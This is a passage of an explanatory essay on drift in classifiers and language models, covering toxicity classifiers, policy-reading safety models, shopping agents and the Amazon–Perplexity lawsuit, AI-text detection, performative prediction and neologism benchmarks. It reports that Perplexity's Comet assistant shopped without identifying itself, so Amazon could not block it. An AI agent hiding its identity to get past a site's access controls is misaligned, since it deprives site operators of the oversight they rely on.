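Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changes to the classifier by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed collection of texts for testing language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The texts were the same, so the whole difference came from the classifier. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older model's published score could have seen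 an improvement even if both models had written the same text.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat such a check. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare a new classifier's scores with these, but they won't be able to find out how Perspective would have scored a new text.

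Commercial language models present a similar problem. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Perspective's retraining fits the definition of product drift, since Jigsaw replaced the model but kept the name.

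Facchini's experiment tested investment decisions, not toxicity ratings. In September 2025 and again a year later, GPT-4.1 received 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a start-up, identical except for the founder's name, gender and university. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. French names initially had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over White American names, which disappeared in the second run. Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second run and found a university gap of 0.38, so the gap had changed much more over the year than between the two later runs.

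The evidence that the model's behaviour changed is moderately strong. A joint test of nine such effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test after correction for multiple comparisons. Facchini also can't tell from the outputs whether version drift or product drift was the cause. Of the study's four original models, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. A platform relying on one of the other three would have had to find a replacement.

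### Classifiers that read the policy

A platform might be able to change its rules without training a new classifier if the classifier received the policy as input with each post. OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can read the reasoning, revise the policy and try again. Because they can download the models and run them themselves, they can also keep one version as long as they like, which protects them from the provider changes that Facchini describes.

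OpenAI based the models on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Right under all policies at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
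| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first test is very strict because a model gets credit for a text only if its verdicts are right under every policy supplied. With seven policies, a model that was independently right 90% of the time on each would score about 48%. On the other two tests, the extra training raised the larger model's F1 by only about 2.5 points.

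The 2022 test set is a small example of ontological drift. Its labels no longer quite matched OpenAI's current policies, so the company adapted one of those policies for the test. With a classifier that reads the policy, this only required editing the text. A traditional classifier trained on the current policy would have been marked wrong wherever that policy differed from the adapted one.

Models that read a policy are flexible, but OpenAI says that they need a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. In some of the company's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. To save money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to examine. But if those classifiers were trained on an older policy, they may never pass on content that a broader new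 rule would ban.

Running Google's Gemini 3.5 on Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 Bluesky posts cost up to $49 per configuration. At that rate, moderating the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, avoided these fees and processed 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the short descriptions of each violation.

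Another approach stores past decisions instead of a long policy. In *Case as Judge* (2026), a program finds the stored cases most similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote of their current labels. Moderators can then change the policy by relabelling cases, without changing the underlying models. After Meta's revision, for instance, they could relabel as permitted the stored posts that call gay people mentally ill. This would work only if the program treated those posts as sufficiently different from similar claims about religious groups, which are still banned. Otherwise, the relabelled cases would count towards permitting those claims too.

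### Whether a rewritten policy has the intended effect

Giving a model more of a policy can change its decisions. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed enforcement rules to short descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of those posts were unsafe, so both scores are uncertain.

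Some models accept a policy but don't follow it well. Llama Guard, a model specialised in AI safety, had an F1 of 0.14 on the same posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. It still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy. It may have learned its original categories so firmly that a new policy can't easily replace them.

A better way to test a rule change is to rewrite the policy and compare the verdicts. Weng and colleagues did this with five language models that judge whether AI agents have acted safely. They switched from a strict policy to a lenient one covering the same risks, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", the intended direction.

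The size of the change is harder to judge. One model changed more than twice as many verdicts as another in response to the same relaxation, so at least one of them must have relaxed too much or too little. A platform that instructs its classifier to be "more lenient" can predict that it will allow more posts, but not how many more.

The researchers also reworded policies without changing their meaning, and three independent annotators checked that each new version was equivalent to the original. For three of the four smaller models, the rewording changed between 3.5% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. For two of those three, moving the exceptions from within the rules to a separate section at the start was the most disruptive edit. This could matter for a rule like Meta's, which has a permission about gender and sexual orientation inside a general ban on insults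 about mental illness.

Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic policy changes with "comparable strength". Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed 32% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient and 3.6% when only the wording changed. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59% in the first case and showed no excess changes in the second.

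Even so, 6.3% of verdicts differed between two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with an identical policy. If a platform runs 10,000 posts through an old policy and a new one, several hundred verdicts could differ for reasons unrelated to the rewrite. Running the old policy twice would show roughly how many verdicts change without a rewrite.

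## Telling people from machines

Meta rewrote its policy and so changed what its classifiers should look for. The meanings of "human visitor" and "human-written text" have changed without anyone rewriting a rule, because people now browse and write with the help of AI.

Websites have long sorted visitors into people and bots, which are programs that load pages and submit forms automatically. Bot detectors look for signs of automation, such as clicks faster than a person could make or an internet address in a data centre. If the signs are strong, the site may block the visitor or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Sites made exceptions for some programs, such as search engine crawlers, but automation at a login or checkout page was a reasonable warning sign because the program might well be testing stolen passwords or buying up scarce goods for resale.

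AI agents make it harder for a shop to tell people from machines. A customer can say what to buy, and the agent finds the product and places the order. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that does this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The customer's own browser sends every request to the shop, so the shop sees the customer's usual computer and account even though a program is choosing the clicks.

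### One purchase under three rules

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for under $60. A shop could label the visit according to whether it is automated, whether the account holder authorised it, or whether it does harm. The table compares this purchase with four other visits.

| Visit | Automated | Authorised by the account holder | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer buys the grinder by hand | No | Yes | No |
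| Agent buys the grinder for the customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent buys 200 concert tickets for a customer who resells them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program tries stolen passwords | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thief types in a stolen password | No | No | Yes |

The agent that buys the grinder is automated, like the program that tries stolen passwords, but it is authorised and harmless, like the customer who shops by hand. The ticket purchase shows that authorisation and harm can also lead to different classifications. When most programs at the checkout were hostile, sorting by automation, authorisation or harm usually gave the same result, so a developer could train a detector on whichever labels were easiest to get.

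Labeling visits by automation and labeling them by harm give different results once customers use agents. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 automated checkouts a day, of which 950 are harmful. Customers' agents then add 1,000 harmless checkouts a day, and the detector flags those too. Its precision stays at 100% under the automation rule, because all 2,000 flagged visits are automated, but falls from 95% to 47.5% under the harm rule. A team would measure this change as concept drift if it labeled visits by harm, but only as an increase in bots if it labeled them by automation.

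### Amazon and Perplexity

A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity is about a similar disagreement. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. Amazon could have used the string to recognise and block the assistant.

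In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents don't look at advertisements (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). If so, Amazon does lose something when an agent buys the grinder, but few people would call that loss harm in the way a stolen password is.

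The main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Her order treats the user's permission and the site's authorisation as separate, so an account holder can consent to a visit that the site has forbidden.

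The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested picturing a user who gives Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers (reported by Stockopedia). The court instead held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

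The ruling is narrow because it depends on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent built another way, so two agents could buy the same grinder for the same customer and only one of them break the law. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. A Comet visit can therefore count as a customer's visit under the anti-hacking law and an unauthorised agent's visit under Amazon's contract, so a developer can't rely on the law alone to label it.

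In a comment on the ruling below McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. If websites can exclude people by contract, users may incur serious liability by visiting a site without checking its terms. But site operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors, though he expects them to claim more than they should.

On 10 September, the appeals court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while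 Meta says the agent can't see passwords.

*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December a judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads.

### Agents that identify themselves

A user-agent string is weak evidence even when an agent sends one, because any program can copy another's. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to develop something harder to forge. In its draft design, the company that runs an agent keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key on its website. The agent uses the private key to add a digital signature to each request, and the site it is visiting checks the signature with the public key. The signature covers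 details such as the site's name and an expiry time, so a copy won't work on another site or after it expires.

A valid signature proves which company's key signed the request, but not that a customer asked for the purchase or that the purchase is harmless. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, deals with authorisation separately, through signed statements of what the customer has told the agent to buy. A shop that used both would have evidence about automation and authorisation, but would still need to judge harm from what the visitor does.

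Signing is also voluntary, and an agent that signs is easier to block. Perplexity could already have identified its assistant to Amazon but chose not to. Signatures will probably work best at shops that welcome agents, where a developer benefits from being recognised.

Unidentified agents also make the traffic hard to measure. Most published figures come from companies that sell protection against bots. One of them, Imperva, estimated in its *2025 Bad Bot Report* that programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that "bad bots" produced 37%. These figures cover all automation, including crawlers, and don't give the share of visits made by agents on a customer's instructions. To measure that share, an independent researcher would need a way to recognise an agent inside a customer's own browser, which the shops haven't found.

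### Drafted, edited and influenced text

The category "human-written text" has split in a similar way. A person can sign a text that a model drafted, or write a draft and have a model edit it. A person can also write every word unaided, but with a vocabulary partly picked up from reading model output. The same tell-tale words may appear in all three cases.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had become unexpectedly common in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, published between 2010 and 2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would have contained it without language models, then compared this with the actual share. "Delves" was among the words that had risen far above their trend. The excess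 words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that reflect a style, whereas those of the pandemic had mostly been nouns for the subject under study.

The researchers used the gap to estimate how many abstracts a model had processed. If a group of words should appear in 20% of abstracts but appears in 30%, something new accounts for at least 10% of all abstracts. They put the share at 13.5% or more in 2024, and at about 40% in some groups of papers. They call the estimate a lower bound because a model can edit an abstract without leaving any of the chosen words in it.

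The estimate covers drafted and edited abstracts together. It also assumes that scientists writing unaided would have kept to the old trend. If some of them have picked up "delve" from what they read, the gap includes their abstracts, and 13.5% is no longer strictly a lower bound.

Speech offers a way to test that assumption because a model can't edit a spontaneous sentence. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release. Some academics may have read from a script that a model helped write, but this is less likely in a conversation.

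*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22.1 million words, drawn only from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Words that models overuse became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent trend. This makes a general change of topic a poor explanation, but it doesn't establish that the speakers learned the words from models, because some of the words might have been coming into fashion anyway. There is fairly good evidence that people's vocabulary has changed, but weaker evidence that models caused it.

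### What happens to a detector's errors

A detector's error rate depends on which texts count as human-written. In a hypothetical school, students submit 1,000 essays: 700 they wrote unaided, 200 they wrote and a model edited, and 100 a model drafted. A detector flags 1% of the unaided essays, 60% of the edited ones and 95% of the drafted ones, or 222 in all.

| What the school prohibits | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Share of permitted essays flagged |
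|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting by a model | 95 | 127 | 43% | 14% |
| Drafting or editing by a model | 215 | 7 | 97% | 1% |

The detector and the essays are the same in both rows. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1%, and a school that lets students correct their grammar with a model would still wrongly flag 14% of permitted essays.

People whose writing has been influenced by models cause errors under either rule. If the detector relies on vocabulary and the unaided students start to use more of the words common in model output, it might flag 3% of their essays. The school would then wrongly suspect 21 students instead of 7, and no change to its rule would help them.

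Tests from 2025 suggest that good detectors separate the two extremes well. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial ones did much better, and the best of them made almost no errors on longer passages. Experienced people can do it too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often use language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

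Human text that a model has edited is harder to classify. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had models polish human writing to different degrees and ran the results through about a dozen detectors. The detectors often flagged text with only minimal polishing and were poor at telling light editing from heavy editing. One remedy is to estimate how much a model has changed a text instead of labelling it either human or AI. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that does this. It reached an F1 of 90.4% in sorting texts into human, AI and mixed, though that figure comes from its developer, Pangram, which sells AI-text detection.

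The effect of influence on false positives is harder to test. To measure false positives, researchers need texts they know were written without a model's help, and the safest source is writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But people who wrote then couldn't have picked up its vocabulary, so a detector could keep an excellent score on their texts while flagging more and more of today's unaided writers. Recordings of people writing under supervision would make a better test set.

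### When people respond to the category

Writers also react to being suspected. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this kind of feedback a looping effect in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995). People who learn how others classify them may change their behaviour, and the classification may then no longer fit. Hacking contrasted people with things such as quarks, which have no awareness of being classified.

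"Delve" may be an example. Geng and Trotta (2025) report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that the word became less common in academic abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT. "Significant", which models also favour but which attracts less suspicion, kept rising. Writers may have started to delete "delve", whether they or a model had written it. Newer models may also use it less, so deletion by writers is a plausible but unproven explanation.

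Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) modeled this feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. In their framework, the distribution is D(θ), where θ stands for the deployed model's parameters, because people act differently depending on which model is in use. When the developer retrains the model on current data and deploys it, people respond and the data change again.

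A model is at a stable point, θ*, if retraining on the data that it brings about would return the same model:

θ* = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example Z, and argmin means the value of θ that makes the average loss smallest. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The number ε limits how strongly people respond. If the parameters θ move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ as θ moves away from its best value, and its slope must change by at most β when θ or the data move by one unit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

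As a simple example, let θ be a detector's estimate of how many model-favoured words people use per 10,000 words of their own writing. The detector treats texts well above θ as suspicious, so writers can use these words freely when θ is high but avoid them when it is low. With the loss ½(Z − θ)², the best estimate is the average of the data, and γ and β both equal 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

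Suppose that when writers respond weakly, their average is 4 + 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. When they respond strongly, their average is 1.5θ − 4, so ε is 1.5. The stable point is 8 in both cases, since 4 + 0.5 × 8 and 1.5 × 8 − 4 both equal 8. The developer starts with an estimate of 12.

| Retraining | Weak response (ε = 0.5) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
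| 2 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 28.25 |

With the weak response, the distance to 8 halves each time. With the strong response, it grows by half each time, and more frequent retraining would only speed this up. Real writers wouldn't keep raising their use of "delve" forever, so the response would stop being linear at some point.

The theorem also assumes that people respond to the same model in the same way every time. It doesn't cover the arrival of something new, such as the first shopping agents. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because another might make fewer errors once people had adapted to it.

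Bot detection could settle at a bad stable point of this kind. If a shop blocks every agent that signs its requests, developers have a reason to stop signing. The only signed agents left in the shop's traffic are then the few it blocks, so retraining on that traffic would not correct the detector. The unsigned agents keep shopping, and the shop records them as people.

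## Language models and words that change after training

A large language model learns most of its vocabulary in one long round of training, unlike a bot detector, which a shop can retrain on last week's visits. The model then keeps that vocabulary while people invent new words and use old ones in new ways.

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers to make better predictions. It learns a summary of how people used the word "broadcast" up to the training cutoff: which words appeared around it, in what kinds of text and how often. If a use became common only in the last months before the cutoff, older uses may far outnumber it in the training data.

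### New words, new senses and new referents

A new word, such as the expression Chinese internet users coined for "keyboard warrior", may be missing from what a model learned in training. An old word can also gain a new sense. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese for "fish farming" now also describes keeping several romantic prospects at once. In other cases, a word keeps its sense but its referent, the thing it picks out, changes. "The pope" referred to Francis in March 2025 and to Leo XIV in June.

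Strictly speaking, only "fish farming" changed its meaning. "Keyboard warrior" is a new term, and the election of a pope and Messi's change of club are new facts about existing categories.

New senses are also the hardest of these changes to notice because the word looks the same, as the sector code did when the companies under it changed.

### Measuring a change of meaning

Researchers measure changes in a word's meaning with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program calculates from the words that appear near a given word. Words that appear near similar words get vectors that point in similar directions. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky calculated separate vectors for each decade of large historical text collections and compared them.

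The vectors of two decades can't be compared directly, because training determines the angles between words but leaves the axes arbitrary. The researchers therefore align them first. Let W(t) be a table with one column for each word's vector in decade t. The alignment is the matrix

R = argmin ‖Q W(t) − W(t+1)‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so R minimises the total squared distance between the words' old and new vectors. The condition QᵀQ = I permits only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between words within a decade. If a is a word's old vector after this rotation and b is its new vector, the change is their cosine distance:

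1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

"Broadcast", one of the paper's examples, once meant scattering seed and later meant transmitting signals. The vectors below are made up and have only two dimensions. The table shows three words from a large vocabulary, and a quarter turn fits nearly all of that vocabulary.

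| Word | Old vector | New vector | Old vector after the turn | Distance without the turn | Distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| signal | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| broadcast | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 1.8 | 0.4 |

All three words seem to have changed until the turn is applied. After that, only "broadcast" has moved, from the direction of "seed" most of the way towards "signal".

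The method measures movement relative to the rest of the vocabulary, so it works only if most words keep their meanings. If these three words were the whole vocabulary, the best rotation would be about 107 degrees instead of 90. The distance would then be only 0.19 for "broadcast" and 0.04 for each of the two unchanged words.

### Changes of use and sampling noise

A large distance shows that a word's use has changed, but its meaning may not have. Hamilton and colleagues used three methods of calculating vectors, and for each they examined the ten words that had moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of the ten had changed meaning with word2vec, the best method for this purpose, compared with four and one with the other two. "Male" was a borderline case, since it means what it always did but now appears in discussions of gender equality. "Romance" had moved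 because the covers of some novels carried advertisements.

They also looked for regularities across English, French, German and Chinese, and proposed that a word's rate of change Δ depends on its frequency f and on d, a measure of how many senses it has:

Δ ∝ f^β₁ × d^β₂

The exponent for frequency was between −1.24 and −0.30, which means common words changed more slowly. The exponent for senses was between 0.08 and 0.53, so words with many senses changed faster than equally common words with few. The researchers estimated the number of senses from the variety of contexts in which a word appears. They standardised the rates before fitting the model, so the exponents don't give the literal effect of doubling a word's frequency.

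Both regularities may come more from noise than from real changes in meaning. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, repeated the analysis on a century of English fiction and then on the same texts shuffled at random between decades. Shuffling removes any real change in meaning between decades, yet the correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real texts and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. A rare word's vector depends on few examples, so it differs noticeably between two samples of the same text, and this difference looks like a change in meaning.

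Frequency and number of senses together explained 68% of the variation in the real texts and 60% in the shuffled ones, so a little of the effect remained after this control. In reply to the criticism, *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that averaging over several aligned samples reduces the noise, and that the real texts then give clearly different results from the shuffled ones. Common words may change more slowly, but the original estimates can't be accepted as they stand.

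The shuffling test is useful to anyone who monitors words for drift. If a rare drug name moves by 0.3 between two years of hospital notes, and by the same amount when the notes are shuffled between the years, that movement is not evidence that doctors now use the name differently.

### Korean words from before and after the cutoff

The simplest test for a language model is to ask it what a word means. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, dated each by its earliest known use, and tested 21 models with cutoffs or release dates between 2021 and 2026. They scored each model separately on words from before and after its cutoff. The table gives averages for the 13 proprietary models, which their developers offer only as a service.

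| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given nothing else | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

Giving the models one sentence raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points for the earlier words and 20 for the later ones, but they still failed to define about two-thirds of the later words. Only exact definitions counted as correct. The eight open-weight models did much worse, defining 11.1% of the earlier words and 1.1% of the later ones when they had no sentence.

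The gap-filling scores are weak evidence of what a model had learned before the test. Models chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they couldn't define, presumably because they could infer the answer from the sentence and the other options.

Some of the 11.1% probably comes from inferring a word's meaning from its parts. This is easier for the Korean for "economically inactive youth", which combines ordinary words for "rested" and "youth", than for the word for a sudden awkward silence, which keeps one syllable from each of three words. Some "later" words may also be older than they seem, since people can use a word for a while before it appears in a text that researchers can find. Both effects would overstate the models' knowledge of later words.

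A later training cutoff gives only limited help with new words. In a comparison of five models, the share of words from its own cutoff year that each model could define ranged from 13% to 30%. Text about a new word takes time to accumulate, so a model can have seen few examples of words that first appeared in its cutoff year.

### Old words with new senses

Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses because they are hard to date. The first appearance of a new word can be recorded, but no single moment marks when a new use of "fish farming" becomes an established sense. In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used dictionary updates as dates. A third of the terms they selected were old words with new meanings, such as "doctor" in the sense of fatally injuring a person or animal. But a dictionary may add a sense long after people start using it, so a newly added sense may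 already be in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest recent test, using 4,759 Chinese neologisms, 850 of which are old words with new senses. They gave 18 models two tasks. One was to define the expression, and the other was to pick, from four sentences containing the same word, the one that used the new sense.

| Model | Defined the new sense | Picked the sentence with the new sense |
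|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.1% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 19.3% | 91.0% |

A model could score well in the last column without having met the new sense before, because three of the four sentences used the standard sense and it could pick the odd one out. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence than Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle different senses well in context. Gemma3-4B picked the right sentence 91% of the time but could define only a fifth of the senses. The model was also told in the question that a new sense was present, which an ordinary user wouldn't mention.

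Models scored no worse at defining new senses than at defining newly coined words, of which GPT-5.1 defined 49.1%. But Zhao and colleagues didn't separate the expressions by each model's training cutoff, and some of the expressions are years old. The results therefore show that models have gaps in this part of the vocabulary, but not how many of them exist because a sense arose after training.

### Definitions, current documents, retraining and editing

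The easiest remedy is to put the missing information in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 1,058 expressions that three leading models had all failed to define. With one example sentence per expression, the models defined 37% to 50% of them, and with three sentences they defined 53% to 67%. Another language model had written the sentences using the definitions, so they may be more informative than sentences people write for each other. The benefit also varies by task. In *KoNeoBench* (2026), another Korean test, usage examples helped only modestly when models had to assign a word to a specialised field.

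A definition can help a model less when the word is already familiar from training. Kim and colleagues asked models how words had been formed, for example by blending or abbreviation. Adding the correct definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after the training cutoff but only 3.3 points for earlier ones. The researchers conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. If so, definitions would also help less with new senses of existing words, because those words are already familiar. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since the study tested how words are formed rather than what they mean, and the two groups contained different words.

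Someone also has to know which words need a definition, because nobody announces when a word gains a new sense. By contrast, a company that rewrites its own content rules can give the new text to a policy-reading classifier the same day.

Retrieval doesn't need such a list. A program searches a collection of current documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the prompt. This works particularly well when a word's referent has changed, since a recent article about the pope will contain his name. For new Korean words, Kim and colleagues found that web search narrowed the gap between earlier and later words but didn't close it. Retrieval can also fail when an old word gains a new meaning, because a model that treats "fish farming" as an ordinary expression may not search for it.

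A model also has to read the retrieved text correctly, which may be harder when the text differs from what it saw in training. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested this with passages from six question-answering tests. They searched Wikipedia's revision histories for other versions of the passages that still contained the answer, then grouped the results by how similar each version was to the article in a model's training data. All eight models had public training data and at most 13 billion parameters.

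The models' accuracy generally fell as passages became less similar to their training data. In the worst example, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 71.1% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the passage closely matched its training data and 12.5% when the passage was least similar. People's accuracy on questions from the same groups didn't consistently decline, so the edits hadn't made the passages unreadable. The effect was smaller on questions that required combining several facts.

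A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, possibly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage would score close to zero on the rest. The low score may therefore mean that the model used what it had learned in training instead of the passage, although the group could also contain few questions. If the model did ignore the passage, retrieval would be least reliable where the current text differs most from the old version.

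The study measures something closer to covariate shift, not a change of meaning, because the wording changed while the right answer stayed the same. The models were also small, and larger ones may handle unfamiliar text better.

Continued training changes the model itself by training it further on recent text. The closest evidence of its effect comes from comparing models with different training cutoffs. Models with later cutoffs defined more of the recent Korean words, but each still missed most words from the final year of its training data. Deng and colleagues also found that later cutoffs covered only some of the new English terms. Training therefore works better for words that have been in use for some time, and prompts or retrieval have to cover the most recent ones.

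Model editing is a narrower intervention in which a developer changes a small part of the model's internal numbers so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, such as who the pope is. The edit should also change the answer to "Where was the pope born?" but not to "Who was pope in 2020?" Deng and colleagues cite work by Cohen and colleagues on deciding which connected facts should change.

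Editing is poorly suited to new senses. The pope's name is a single fact, but a word's sense affects how a model should read every sentence containing that word, and the old sense has to remain available for people who actually farm fish. Deng and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to test editing. The Korean and Chinese results concern added context and later cutoffs, so they don't show how well editing would work for new words or senses.

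### A retrieval index that goes stale

Retrieval systems go out of date in a different way. Many use an embedding model, a program that turns a whole text into a vector. The system calculates a vector for every document in advance and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and returns the documents whose vectors are closest.

The most obvious problem is an index that lacks recent documents or still contains superseded ones. A less visible problem arises when a company replaces the embedding model but keeps the old index. The new model has its own axes, so comparing its vectors with the stored ones is like comparing vectors from two decades without aligning them. In the earlier example, the new model's vector for "seed" is (0, 1), which was the old model's vector for "signal". A search for "seed" would therefore return documents about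 signals, even though neither word has changed meaning.

Rotating the stored vectors would fix this for most words, but not for "broadcast". The old model placed that word near "seed", so it would have placed even a new document about a radio broadcast too close to documents about agriculture. A rotation moves all the stored vectors together, so it can't separate that document from the ones about sowing. The company has to calculate new vectors from the original texts.

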